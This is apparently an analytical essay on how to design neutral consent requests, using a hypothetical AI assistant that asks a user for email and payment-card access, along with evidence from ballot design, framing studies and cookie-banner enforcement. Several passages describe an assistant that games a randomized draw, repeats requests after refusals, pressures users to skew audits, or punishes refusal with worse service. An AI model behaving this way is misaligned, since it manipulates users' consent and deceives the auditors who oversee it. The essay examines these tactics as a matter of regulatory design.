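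In the example, the criterion identifies 300 clear acceptances and 500 clear refusals, but leaves the 200 frame-followers unclassified. If a consent rule treats them as refusing, 300 people grant access, the same number as when everyone sees the frame that favours refusal. The numbers match because nobody is assumed to defy the frame, so anyone who accepts when it favours refusal would also accept when it favours acceptance. A single request in the frame that favours refusal then gives the same result as asking in both frames, and a second request is worth making only if there are many defiers.

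Another drawback of the second request is the extra prompts. Asking everyone twice takes 2,000 prompts instead of 1,000. If a coin toss picks the first frame and only those who accept are asked again, the second request still adds about 400 prompts.

The first answer may also influence the second. Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people see the frames can change their behaviour. A user who has just said yes might say yes again to avoid contradicting herself, and she would then look like a consistent chooser even if her choice depended on the frame. Waiting a week between the two requests might weaken that tendency, but it would give the assistant another week of conversation with her.

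### Fixing the form or drawing it by lot

A regulator who fixes one form for everyone can choose whether it leans toward acceptance or refusal. In the example, a form that leans toward refusal produces no framed acceptances but 200 framed refusals. If frame-followers want the same things as everyone else, 75 of those refusals are mistakes. That may be reasonable when the request is for standing access to a payment card, but less so when the access is harmless and most people would benefit from it.

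With a fixed form, the regulator learns little about the form's effect. If all 1,000 users see the same form and 30 percent accept, there might be 200 users whose answer depends on the frame, or none. The regulator may know which answer the form favors, but not by how much. Showing each user a randomly chosen frame lets the regulator estimate the difference in acceptance between the frames. In the example, this difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points either way for 1,000 users.

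A regulator could combine the two methods by fixing the form for most people and randomizing it for a sample. If 100,000 users receive the request and 5,000 are in the sample, the margin of error falls to about three points. But half the sample sees the frame that favours acceptance, and about 500 people grant access because of it. The regulator would be exposing them to that frame only to measure its effect on everyone else.

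### The browser ballot that was not random

Randomizing the order of options protects users only if every order is equally likely. In 2009, Microsoft settled a European antitrust case over bundling Internet Explorer with Windows. It agreed to show many Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers, and first proposed listing the five leading ones alphabetically by company, which would have put Apple's Safari on the left and Internet Explorer in the middle. According to the European Commission, most of the outside parties who commented were concerned about the order, and some said it would favour the left and middle positions. Microsoft therefore promised in its *Commitments* (2009) to display the five browsers "in random order each time".

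Early in 2010, the Slovak technology site DSL.sk tested the screen and found that the order was far from random. For *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, Rob Weir (2010) copied the code from Microsoft's website and ran it 10,000 times in Internet Explorer, the browser in which the screen appeared. He then did the same with a standard method, the Fisher-Yates shuffle. The table covers two of the five browsers and gives the percentage of runs in which each landed in each position.

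| Position from the left | Internet Explorer, Microsoft's code | Chrome, Microsoft's code | Internet Explorer, Fisher-Yates | Chrome, Fisher-Yates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 26 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 13 | 26 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 11 | 37 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 21 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | 20 | 20 |

Microsoft's programmers had used a sorting routine to shuffle items. A sorting routine compares items two at a time, using a small function that decides which comes first. Microsoft's function returned a random result. But sorting depends on consistent comparisons. If A comes before B and B comes before C, the routine can place A before C without comparing them. When the results are random, these shortcuts make items more likely to land in some positions than in others.

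To see the problem, suppose a list starts as A, B, C and the routine inserts each item in turn. It compares B with A and swaps them half the time. It then compares C with whichever item is now second. Half the time C stays last and the routine stops. Otherwise C moves up and the routine compares it with the first item, so C ends up in the middle a quarter of the time and first a quarter of the time. In a fair shuffle, C would land in each position a third of the time. Other sorting routines produce other patterns. When Weir ran the same code in Firefox, Safari came last in 53 percent of the runs and Internet Explorer in 6 percent.

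The Fisher-Yates shuffle draws one of the five browsers at random for the first position, then one of the remaining four for the second, and so on. It makes no comparisons and never moves a browser once it has a position. Each of the 120 possible orders has the same probability, 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2.

The Register's *Microsoft rejiggers EU browser ballot after complaints* (2010) calls Weir a longtime Microsoft critic, but he thought the fault was a beginner's mistake with no bad intent. If the left and middle positions are more valuable, the fault hurt Microsoft's own browser. Microsoft corrected the code within about a week of his post.

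The settlement might not have exposed the fault. Microsoft had agreed to report regularly to the Commission, but the listed indicators were users reached, page views and clicks, none of which shows the order of the browsers. Weir could check the order because the website sent its code to every visitor. If an AI firm chose the version at random on its own servers, an auditor would need a record of which version each user saw.

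The same faulty method would do no harm with Ruth's two buttons, because a single random comparison is a fair coin toss. It would cause problems if the firm added a third option, such as "Allow once".

Equal counts don't prove that a draw is random, either. As Weir points out, a program that steps through a fixed rotation also puts each option in each position equally often. An assistant that knew the rotation could predict which version Ruth would see.

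### When the asker knows the result of the draw

Even a fair draw fails if the assistant learns the result before it finishes talking. If "Do not allow" comes first, the assistant can tell Ruth that the button she needs is the second one. It could also hold the request back until a favourable draw comes up, and then all 200 frame-followers would accept, as if there had been no coin toss.

Asking again after a refusal has much the same effect. With a new toss for each request, about half of the remaining frame-followers accept each time. After three requests, about 475 of the 1,000 users have granted access, compared with 500 when the firm chooses the frame.

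An assistant that changes its wording in response to the draw also spoils the measurement, because Goldin and Reck's method requires that the two groups differ only in the frame they see. Suppose the assistant presses harder whenever the draw selects the frame less favorable to acceptance, so that half of users accept under either frame. The formula would then classify every user as a consistent chooser. An auditor would conclude that the presentation had no effect, even though 200 of every 500 acceptances came from the frame or the extra pressure.

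To prevent this, a separate program could make the draw after the assistant's last message, much as California draws its ballot alphabet after the filing deadline. The program could hide the result from the assistant until Ruth answers, and reuse it whenever the assistant repeats the request to her, so that asking again would not produce a new draw. Hiding the result is harder when the assistant is an agent that can see the user's screen.

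Even with a hidden draw, the assistant can still say the same persuasive things to everyone beforehand. Suppose its remarks raise acceptance from 50 to 60 percent under one frame and from 30 to 40 percent under the other. The measured effect of the frame is still 20 points, but the formula's estimate of acceptance among consistent choosers rises from 37.5 to 50 percent. Anyone using the formula would therefore mistake the effect of the assistant's persuasion for the users' own preference.

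## Balanced wording of the question

Randomizing the order of two buttons doesn't change the wording of the question above them. If the firm writes "Do you agree that your accounts deserve protection?", Ruth reads the same loaded question whichever button comes first. To correct the question, a regulator needs to know which differences in wording change people's answers and what a balanced version would look like.

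### The same choice in different words

Donald Rugg reported a classic test of question wording in 1941. According to CBS News, he asked a random half of his sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Anyone who would not allow the speeches should logically forbid them, but 62 percent of the first group would not allow them, while only 46 percent of the second would forbid them. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask* quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent".

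About one person in six in Rugg's survey seems to have rejected whatever action the question named. If Ruth is like them, she will say no whether the assistant asks "Should I be allowed to read your inbox?" or "Should I be forbidden to read your inbox?", so it will get access only with the second wording.

Doctors face a similar problem when they describe the risks of a treatment. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked people to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. The participants were 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Surgery was riskier at first but better in the long run. Of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the operation and 34 were alive after five years. Of 100 who had radiation, all survived the treatment and 22 were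 alive after five years. Some participants saw these results as the number of patients who would live, and others saw them as the number who would die. The share who preferred radiation was 18 percent with the survival figures and 44 percent with the mortality figures.

The shift appeared among the physicians as well as the patients and students. It probably occurred because ten deaths versus none looks like a bigger difference than 90 survivors versus 100.

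McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery attracted more people when they knew which treatment was which, and when they saw life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving to each date. Those changes go beyond framing, because naming a treatment lets people draw on what they already believe about it, and an average life expectancy hides the risk of dying during surgery.

These results may not carry over to real decisions. A later Cochrane review (2011) of experiments on the framing of health information found little consistent effect on what people did. Someone imagining a cancer has only the figures on the page, whereas a real patient has usually talked to a doctor and perhaps to relatives.

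### Four ways to balance a question

Suppose the assistant asks Ruth this:

> Do you agree that I should keep watching your accounts, so that you don't lose money to charges like this one?
>
> [ Agree ]  [ Disagree ]

The question mentions only one of the two outcomes, so Ruth has to work out what refusing would mean. A regulator can fix this by naming both outcomes: "Should the assistant have standing access to your email and payment card, or no standing access?"

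The buttons need to change as well. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. In Chatham House's *The EU Referendum vote will go to whoever offers a safer future* (2015), a pollster says his instinct is to avoid yes/no questions for this reason. If the buttons read "Standing access" and "No standing access", Ruth has to choose between two options and can't simply agree.

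The phrase "so that you don't lose money" mentions only one consequence of granting access. To balance it, the regulator can give a gain and a loss for each option. If there are figures, the request can show both sides, such as how many users had an unwanted payment and how many did not.

An assistant could obey all of this with a vivid paragraph about the money it has just saved and five words about the risk. The last technique is therefore to give each option about the same length and detail. The request might then read:

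> Should the assistant have standing access to your email and payment card, or no standing access?
>
> With standing access, it can look for wrongful charges without your help. It can also make payments that you did not want.
>
> With no standing access, it cannot make such payments on its own. You would have to look for wrongful charges yourself.
>
> [ Standing access ]  [ No standing access ]

None of these techniques determines what to call the thing being requested. Apple's iPhone prompt, for instance, uses the word "tracking", where an advertiser might say "personalised advertising".

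Plain language isn't neutral either. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment by Hillary Shulman and colleagues with 240 registered voters in Ohio. People who knew little about a ballot measure tended to vote yes when the wording was simple, and to vote no or abstain when it was full of jargon. A plain-language rule for consent screens may therefore increase acceptances, so an asker seeking a yes has its own reasons to write clearly. The rule still seems worthwhile, because users can't make much of a decision about words they don't understand.

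### How the UK tests a referendum question

When a bill in the UK Parliament proposes a referendum, the Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, must by law report on whether voters will understand the question. According to a statement on Parallel Parliament (2013), the question should be clear, simple, to the point and unambiguous. The Commission runs interviews and focus groups, writes to interested groups and takes advice from experts on plain language and accessibility. Its guidelines also require the question to be neutral, which the Electoral Commission (2015) defines as not misleading voters or encouraging them to "consider one response more favourably than another".

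For the 2014 referendum on Scottish independence, the Scottish Government proposed to ask:

> Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?

Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes how the research firm tested this wording for the Commission in late 2012. It interviewed 203 people and held ten focus groups with 62 participants. They found the question easy to understand and could answer it as they intended. But many of them, including supporters of independence, thought that "Do you agree" pushed people toward yes. Some raised this without prompting, according to the Commission's report, excerpted in Pack's *Electoral Commission rejects SNP's wording for independence referendum* (2013). Lord Ashcroft Polls' *Electoral Commission rejects SNP's biased referendum question* (2013) quotes one voter as saying of voting no that "it goes against the grain with that word".

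Participants did not expect the phrase to change the result much, because they thought it would sway only people who were very undecided or "easily led". The Commission still recommended changing the question to "Should Scotland be an independent country?" Its commissioner for Scotland, John McCormick, explained that a question must "be, and be seen to be, neutral" (The Courier, *Electoral Commission rejects Scottish Government's independence referendum question*). The Scottish Government accepted the new wording in January 2013.

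The question about membership of the European Union took two rounds of changes.

| Stage | Question | Answers | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 bill | Do you think that the United Kingdom should be a member of the European Union? | Yes / No | A few people did not know that the UK was already a member |
| 2015 bill | Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union? | Yes / No | Names only one option and gives "yes" to the status quo |
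| 2016 ballot | The 2015 question with "or leave the European Union" added at the end | Remain a member of the European Union / Leave the European Union | |

In 2013, the Electoral Commission offered Parliament both later versions. It had not had time to test the longer one fully, but it knew that people saw some bias in every yes/no version that made the UK's membership clear, as LSE's *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament about the wording of any referendum* reports. The government put the shorter version in its 2015 bill. The research agency GfK then ran five focus groups and 89 interviews, and the Commission also consulted campaigners. The Commission concluded that the shorter version was "not significantly leading". It still recommended the longer one, because people who wanted to leave might not accept a vote to remain if they thought the question had been unfair. BBC News'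 *EU referendum* reported that the government would accept the change.

These tests show whether people think a question is biased. To find out whether the wording changes their answers, pollsters have to give different versions to different people, as Rugg did. Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who publishes opinion polls, had tried this in Scotland before the Commission reported. With the "Do you agree" question, 41 percent supported independence and 59 percent opposed it. Adding "or disagree" changed the figures to 39 and 61, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Support for independence fell to 33 percent when the question offered a choice between becoming independent and remaining part of the United Kingdom.

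ComRes and ICM made similar comparisons for the EU question in 2015. ComRes' *Daily Mail EU Poll June 8th 2015* (2015) reports the first, and Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* presents both. The table shows the lead, in percentage points, of the side named in the one-sided question.

| Poll | Side named in the one-sided question | Its lead with that question | Its lead when the question named both sides |
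|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Ashcroft, Scotland | Independence | −18 | −34 |
| ICM, EU | Staying in | 18 | 10 |
| ComRes, EU | Staying in | 27 | 18 |

In all three polls, support fell for the side that had been the only one named in the earlier question. That side wanted change in Scotland and the status quo in the EU polls, so a general preference for the status quo can't explain the pattern. Voters may have been reluctant to say no, or the longer question may have reminded them of the alternative.

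YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015) found no such effect. YouGov asked more than 2,300 people whether the UK should remain a member of the EU and a similar number whether it should leave, so "yes" meant staying in one version and leaving in the other. Staying led by 7 points in the first version and 8 in the second. If "yes" were worth the eight or nine points that the other EU polls suggest, switching it from one side to the other should have changed the lead by about 17 points. With samples this large, the margin of error on the change is only about five points.

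The ComRes result is less certain. With 500 people per version, its nine-point change is within the margin of error of about 11 points, though ICM's similar figure makes chance a less likely explanation. The interview method may also matter, because ComRes polled by telephone and people may find it harder to say no to an interviewer than to YouGov's online forms.

Even a perfect experiment would show only that two wordings produce different answers. In Ipsos' *How much does the referendum question matter?*, the researchers who tested the Scottish question point out that unless one version is blatantly leading, they can't know which comes closest to the "real" level of support. Goldin and Reck face the same difficulty with frame-followers, whose answers under two frames don't reveal what they want.

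The Commission's focus on perceived bias makes sense for a referendum because the losing side has to accept the result. That focus would protect Ruth less well, because an AI firm that has tried thousands of wordings could find one that seems fair to a focus group and still raises acceptances by ten points. A regulator of consent requests would also need to compare acceptance rates between wordings, and samples would be easy to get because the firm has many users.

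### Equal treatment of unequal options

Medicine has the most detailed standards for balance. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and websites that help people choose between treatments. Under the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), which researchers and clinicians developed, an aid should show the good and bad features of each option in equal detail, with similar fonts and kinds of statistics. It should state chances out of the same number of people over the same period, and give both survival and death rates.

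In trials, patients who use decision aids know more about their options than patients who receive usual care. They also sometimes choose differently, and a 2017 Cochrane review found that they were somewhat less likely to choose major elective surgery. Balanced information can move choices in one direction if patients had previously heard mostly about one treatment, or hadn't known that they could decline it. But the trials don't show how much of the change comes from balance, because decision aids also give patients facts they might not otherwise have heard.

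Critics of balance object that equal treatment misleads people when the options are not equally good. Broadcasters ran into this problem when they gave climate scientists and climate sceptics equal time, which made a settled question look open. The balanced request to Ruth has the same weakness. It gives each option one advantage and one disadvantage, in sentences of about the same length, so she might conclude that the choice is a close one. Suppose the firm's records show the following:

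| Of 1,000 users, over one year | Standing access | No standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered a wrongful charge | 26 | 25 |
| Had a payment they did not want | 10 | 0 |

Standing access now looks like a bad choice, since it helped one more user in 1,000 recover a charge but gave ten an unwanted payment. The table still presents the options equally, because it shows the same outcomes for each, over the same period and for the same number of people. A rule can require this format without requiring the numbers, or the conclusions people draw from them, to favor both options equally.

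The reply works only if somebody chooses the rows fairly. The firm could replace unwanted payments with "hours saved" and make access look excellent without entering anything false. Counts also don't show how much each event matters. Ten unwanted payments of a dollar each may trouble users less than one missed charge of $5,000. The figures above would also come from the firm, which gains from acceptance, so Ruth would need to know whether anyone independent had checked them. IPDAS can take many of its figures from published trials, but a regulator of AI assistants would often have to collect the evidence first.

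The bare question on a referendum ballot avoids these difficulties because it makes no claims about the merits, which the campaigns argue over elsewhere.

### When voters know more than the question

The effect of wording on American ballot measures depends on the campaign. In many states, politicians write the title and summary that voters see. In an experiment described by The Journalist's Resource, Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann showed 828 people a measure on same-sex marriage under different titles. Support was about 39 percent under one title and just over 50 percent under another. In another experiment with measures on minority rights, changing how the wording presented the status quo shifted support by 5 to 8 points, with the largest shifts among the least informed people.

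The political scientist Craig Burnett and a co-author tested whether outside information weakens such effects. Burnett told The Daily Signal (*Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*) that they deliberately chose two issues on which most voters already had firm views. In 2010, 6,101 people across the United States completed their online survey, which presented two ballot measures. One was based on California's Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage, and the other concerned public funding for abortion. They randomly assigned the wording of each measure and randomly selected some participants to see which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side.

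The wording changed support for the measures among people who saw only the ballot text, but it had much less effect on those who also saw the endorsements. Knowing where a familiar group stood apparently gave people a basis for their vote that did not depend on the summary. Few would have found one by reading further, since only 6 percent of participants in a smaller 2012 experiment clicked on a clearly visible link to the full text of the measure.

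A mistake in one California county allowed a test of ballot wording with real votes. Before the 2010 election, a court ordered changes to the wording of two propositions, one about state and local tax revenue and the other about suspending the state's climate law. Fresno County mistakenly used the old text. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* compared Fresno's results with those in the rest of the state, and used a survey to test the same wordings where neither issue had attracted much attention. Wording mattered for measures that voters had heard little about, but had no significant effect after a vigorous campaign. Fresno differs from other counties in many ways, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized one, but its results agree with the survey experiment.

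This makes it hard to say how the change of question affected the EU referendum. Leave won in 2016 by just under four percentage points. If the longer question had still given Leave an extra eight or nine points on polling day, it would have decided the result. But the polls that found such a difference were conducted a year earlier, before the main campaign, and most voters had heard a great deal from both sides by the time they voted. Burnett told The Daily Signal that nobody can know for certain whether wording changed a real election, though he thinks it is safe to infer that it mattered in a close one.

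Rules about wording protect people most when the question is nearly all the information they have. A permission prompt that comes mid-task, from an agent that has said nothing else about the request, is similar to an obscure ballot measure. A fixed template for such requests could remove much of the agent's influence on the answer.

Ruth has other information, but nearly all of it comes from the assistant. In Burnett's experiment, the endorsements came from groups that did not write the ballot text, and in a referendum each campaign can answer the other, but Ruth hears only one side. The conversation may well make her less sensitive to the wording of the request, because she has already made up her mind by the time she reads it.

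## Equal accept and reject options

Whatever the wording of the request, Ruth answers it by pressing a button. Privacy regulators have concentrated on that step. They usually demand symmetric options, meaning accept and reject choices that are equally visible, equally worded and equally easy to use. An inspector can check visibility, wording and ease of use separately.

| Part of symmetry | What to check | Ruth's first screen |
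|---|---|---|
| Steps | The clicks, screens and time each answer takes | One click to accept, a trip to Settings to refuse |
| Visibility | Size and colour, and whether both options are on the first screen | A bold yes and a faint alternative |
| Wording | Whether each label plainly names an answer | "Keep me protected" and "ask me later" |
| Finality | Whether a refusal lasts as long as an acceptance | Access lasts until Ruth withdraws it, but "ask me later" brings the request back |

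A firm can satisfy the first three and still fail the last. It could replace "ask me later" with a "Do not allow" button of the right size, then show Ruth the same request the next morning.

### California's rule

California's consumer privacy law lets people stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information, and it requires consent for some other uses. Section 7004 of the regulations covers the screens on which people make these choices. The text in force since January (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2026) bars businesses from making the path to the more privacy-protective option longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the path to the less protective one. The regulations call this requirement "symmetry in choice", but the rule on paths allows a business to make refusing easier than accepting.

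The regulation gives examples of unequal choices, several of which the agency's 2024 advisory sets beside an equal version:

| Unequal choice | Problem | Equal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out of data sales takes more steps than opting in | Refusing is slower | Opting out takes the same number of steps or fewer |
| "Yes" and "Ask me later" | Nobody can decline | "Yes" and "No" |
| "Accept All" and "More Information" | Refusing takes extra steps | "Accept All" and "Decline All" |
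| A larger or brighter "yes" button | Refusing is harder to notice | Buttons of equal prominence |

The last example is recent and does not appear in the older wording reproduced in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*.

The advisory also includes three sample banners for businesses to assess. One offers "Enhance my experience" and "Other choices". Like "Accept All" and "More Information", this pair has no button for refusing, and its first label describes a benefit instead of the choice being made.

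Other parts of section 7004 deal with tricks that equal buttons would not prevent. A business may not treat silence or the closing of a pop-up as consent. It also may not display a countdown clock beside a consent choice if the offer has no real deadline. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not legally count as consent.

The random button order in Ruth's neutral request could conflict with one provision of the regulation, which calls it confusing for a business to offer "Yes" then "No" consistently and later reverse them, against the consumer's expectation. Choosing a new random order for every request could confuse someone who has learned where "Do not allow" usually is. Keeping the first order chosen for each user, which is already a safeguard against repeated requests, would also avoid this problem.

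The agency judges a design mainly by its effect, but intent remains a factor under the regulation. An unintended effect still makes a design a dark pattern if the business knows of it and doesn't fix it. Under the older wording, such a design only "may still be" one. The change matters for AI firms because software that searches for the request users accept most often can arrive at a manipulative design that no employee intended. The firm's own test results might then show that it knew of the effect.

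### Enforcement since 2025

The agency applied the rule to American Honda in March 2025, in its first decision of this kind. Honda's website used a cookie tool from OneTrust, a compliance vendor. According to JD Supra's *CPPA Announces Enforcement Action Against Automaker*, visitors could click "Allow All" once to accept cookies, but had to click a toggle and then confirm their choice to refuse advertising cookies. The agency ordered Honda to add a "Reject All" option.

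Simpson Thacher's *California Regulator Fines Honda $632,500 for Privacy Violations* (2025) reports that Honda paid the fine although the agency found that the violations affected fewer than 200 Californians. The sum doesn't show how much Honda was fined for one extra click, because McDermott Will & Emery's *CPPA Puts the Brakes on Honda’s Data Privacy Practices* lists four main allegations, including that Honda demanded too much information from people exercising their rights. Honda settled without admitting liability, according to ZwillGen's *In its First Settlement, CPPA Settles with Honda Over Alleged Privacy Violations* (2025).

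Later cases have involved more money but are less informative about symmetry. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) reports that the agency approved a $1.35 million settlement with the retailer Tractor Supply in September 2025, when its staff reported hundreds of investigations and enforcement actions in progress. In March 2026 the agency fined PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to high school events, $1.1 million. Potomac Law's *California Ramps Up Enforcement of Consumer Privacy Opt Out Rights in 2026* says the agency alleged that PlayOn had forced people to click "agree" on its cookie banner. The order uses neither "dark pattern" nor the language of equal choice, according to Venable's *As Olympic Buzz Cools, CalPrivacy’s Settlement with PlayOn Sports Signals Continued CCPA* (2026), although the alleged conduct looks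 like a plain failure of symmetry.

California's attorney general, who shares enforcement with the agency, alleged that Disney gave people tools that seemed to opt them out of data sales but did not fully do so. Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million, the largest penalty under the law at that point, according to Cooley's *A Tale as Old as 2020* (2026). Inspecting only Disney's buttons would not have revealed the problem, so a check on symmetry also has to cover what happens after someone says no. All of these cases ended in settlements, and none produced a contested ruling on how equal two options must be.

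### The European position

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. It does not mention a "reject" button, so European authorities have inferred the need for one from these principles. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) quotes guidance from the UK's data protection authority that a design emphasizing "agree" over "reject" does not comply. It also quotes an adviser to the EU's top court, who wanted accepting and refusing to appear "on an equal footing".

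France's authority, the CNIL, acted on this view in January 2022, when it announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. A year later, a task force of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, reported on how its members judged cookie banners. The large majority considered it unlawful to put an "accept" button on a screen without a way to refuse. A few disagreed, because the EU's cookie law does not explicitly require a reject option. The members declined to set a general standard for colour and contrast, leaving them to be judged case by case, whereas California now treats choices as unequal if the "yes" option is more eye-catching.

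In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to write some of this into law. Its Digital Omnibus proposal would let people refuse with a single click and bar a website from asking again for the same purpose for at least six months. Browsers would eventually have to let people set their preferences once and send them automatically to each site, which would have to respect them. News and other media services would not have to honour these signals. The proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. California already requires businesses to honour browser signals that opt people out of data sales, and the agency alleged that PlayOn had ignored these signals.

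### How much an equal "no" changes

Nouwens and colleagues used a browser extension to measure the effect of a missing reject button. It showed 40 people in the United States a cookie pop-up at every fourth address they visited during their ordinary browsing. Each participant saw eight designs four times each, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers across designs. Removing "reject all" from the pop-up's first page, so that refusing took extra clicks, raised the acceptance rate by 22 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the website and by 23 when it was a banner.

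For comparison, being listed first on the ballot in California's local elections gives a candidate an advantage of about 1.5 points. The causes differ, because voting for the second candidate is as easy as voting for the first, while refusing on a second page takes extra effort and some people never discover the option. In the experiment, 93 percent of interactions never went beyond the first page. Some participants complained that the pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the next page. These findings support the California agency's strictness about Honda's extra step.

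The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated, and many participants came from a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues think these participants should handle consent screens better than most people, so the effect could be larger among other people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the blocking pop-up is 15 to 29 points.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger experiment on a German shopping website, where visitors did not know at first that they were taking part. About 36,000 people each saw one of nine cookie notices. Among notices that offered only an "Accept" option, changing it from a text link to a highlighted button raised the share of visitors who clicked it from 39 to 51 percent on mobile devices and from 21 to 27 percent on computers. Ticking all the boxes in advance had an even stronger effect. About 30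 percent of mobile visitors and 10 percent of computer users then accepted every kind of cookie, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent when they had to tick the boxes themselves.

One of their results complicates the case for a reject button, because more visitors accepted cookies when the notice had both "Accept" and "Decline" than when a plain "Accept" link was the only option. The notices did not block the page, so many visitors ignored them, and the two-button versions got the most responses on mobile devices. An equal reject option may therefore lead people to answer a request they would otherwise have ignored, and some of them will say yes.

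The longest record comes from illow.io, a company that supplies cookie banners to more than 6,000 websites. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, analysed almost 25 million interactions with its banners up to August 2023. (Two of the researchers work for illow.io.) The company changed its European design several times:

| Date | Change | Refusals afterwards, as a share of recorded answers |
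|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Added a "Reject All" button | About 20 percent |
| December 2022 | Gave both buttons the same colour, added an "X" that counted as refusal, and blurred the page behind | About 70 percent |
| January to March 2023 | Stopped blurring the page and moved the banner to the bottom | About 55 percent |

In countries where the banner had neither a reject button nor an "X", refusals barely reached 10 percent. This agrees with the experimental finding that design makes a large difference, but the company made three changes at once in December, so the effect of equal colours cannot be isolated. The figures also include only people who clicked something. Jha and colleagues attribute the later fall in refusals mainly to visitors who ignored the less intrusive banner and so were not counted.

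Nouwens and colleagues found poor compliance when they surveyed British websites in 2019. Of 680 sites that used one of the five leading consent tools, half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6 percent made rejecting as easy as accepting. Only 11.8 percent met that standard and also avoided pre-ticked boxes and treated only a clear action as consent. Krisam and colleagues studied Germany's 500 leading websites and found that 86 percent of those with a reject option still used visual cues to favour acceptance.

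Recent enforcement suggests that the problem has continued since those surveys. In September 2025, the CNIL fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly because its website kept placing cookies after visitors had clicked "reject all".

### Clicking out of habit

A refusal rate that moves from 20 to 70 percent and back to 55 can't measure how many people object to tracking. Jha and colleagues conclude that most visitors just want to get rid of the banner. They refuse when an "X" closes it and counts as refusal, and accept when "Accept All" is the quickest way out.

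The German experiment supports the same conclusion. Visitors took a median of four to five seconds to answer a two-button notice. Of 61 people who clicked a notice and completed the survey, 44 said they clicked because the notice annoyed them, 13 cited habit, and 16 thought the website would not work otherwise. These respondents were a tiny, self-selected fraction of the visitors, but one of Nouwens's participants likewise said they always accepted because it made the window go away.

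People overstate how often they customize their cookie choices. In a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, cited in *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026), 76 percent found cookie banners annoying, but 33 percent said they customized their choices. In the illow.io data, only 8,297 of almost 25 million interactions, or about one in 3,000, accepted some optional categories and refused others. Differences between the two groups of people can't explain so large a gap.

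Equal buttons help by stopping the asker from exploiting these reflexes, but they can't make people think before choosing. In *SoK*, Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023) review 270 papers on internet privacy laws and argue that there is strong evidence against making individuals manage their privacy one choice at a time. Browser signals are one response, because they let a person decide once, when no request is blocking a website they want to use. Similarly, Ruth could set her phone to block all assistants' requests for her payment card, so she would never see them.

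### A price on refusal

Accept and reject buttons can look identical even when rejecting costs money. In late 2023, Meta began offering European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between accepting tracking for personalized advertising and paying a monthly subscription, a model known as "consent or pay". Its defenders argue that advertising pays for the service and that nobody is entitled to have it free on their own terms. Critics reply that consent is not really freely given if people have to pay to refuse.

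The EDPB largely sided with the critics in an April 2024 opinion on large online platforms. It concluded that in most cases these platforms cannot obtain valid consent if users' only choices are to accept tracking or pay, and urged them to consider also offering a free option that uses less personal data for advertising. A year later, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, for not giving users such an option. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would let users choose advertising based on less of their data from January 2026. The EDPB's opinion is not a general ban, and it does not settle what a newspaper or a small website may charge.

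California regulates how businesses present payments for data more than whether they may offer them. Its rule forbids businesses from pre-selecting a financial incentive or making the option to accept it more prominent than the option to refuse.

An AI assistant may give worse service to users who refuse its requests. If Ruth refuses access to her email, the assistant can't search her inbox, and it should tell her so. But suppose it also stops checking statements that she pastes into the chat herself. Her refusal doesn't make that necessary, so the firm would be penalizing her for saying no. A regulator could test for this by giving the assistant the same tasks on two accounts, one with email access and one without, and checking whether it does worse without access on tasks that don't need it.

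### The text above the buttons

Section 7004 bans misleading statements and omissions, but a business can comply and still put true but one-sided text above two equal buttons. Evidence from cookie banners suggests that such text hardly affects what people do. In their last experiment, with 32,225 visitors, Utz and colleagues varied whether the notice said that the site "uses cookies" or "collects your data", and whether it linked to a privacy policy. The wording made a small difference to whether people responded, and the link had no significant effect. An earlier study by Kulyk and colleagues also found that the text of a cookie notice did not significantly affect whether people kept using a website.

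These findings are weaker than they look. Every notice in the German test had unticked boxes, and at most 0.1 percent of visitors accepted all the categories under any wording. Acceptance could hardly fall further, so the test could not have detected wording that discouraged it. People also barely read cookie banners, which limits how much the wording can persuade them. Only 0.22 percent of illow.io's users opened either of the policies linked from its banner.

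Users also gain little from reading the banners. Bećirović and colleagues examined the text of 200 banners and replaced the legal descriptions with plain ones. This lowered the reading level from that of a college graduate to that of a seventh-grader, but the new versions still lacked any information the websites had left out.

Unlike someone dismissing a banner, Ruth has been reading the assistant's messages because she wanted its help, and the remarks just above her buttons concern her own money. A result about text that people ignore is therefore weak evidence of how they respond to messages they requested.

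### After Ruth says no

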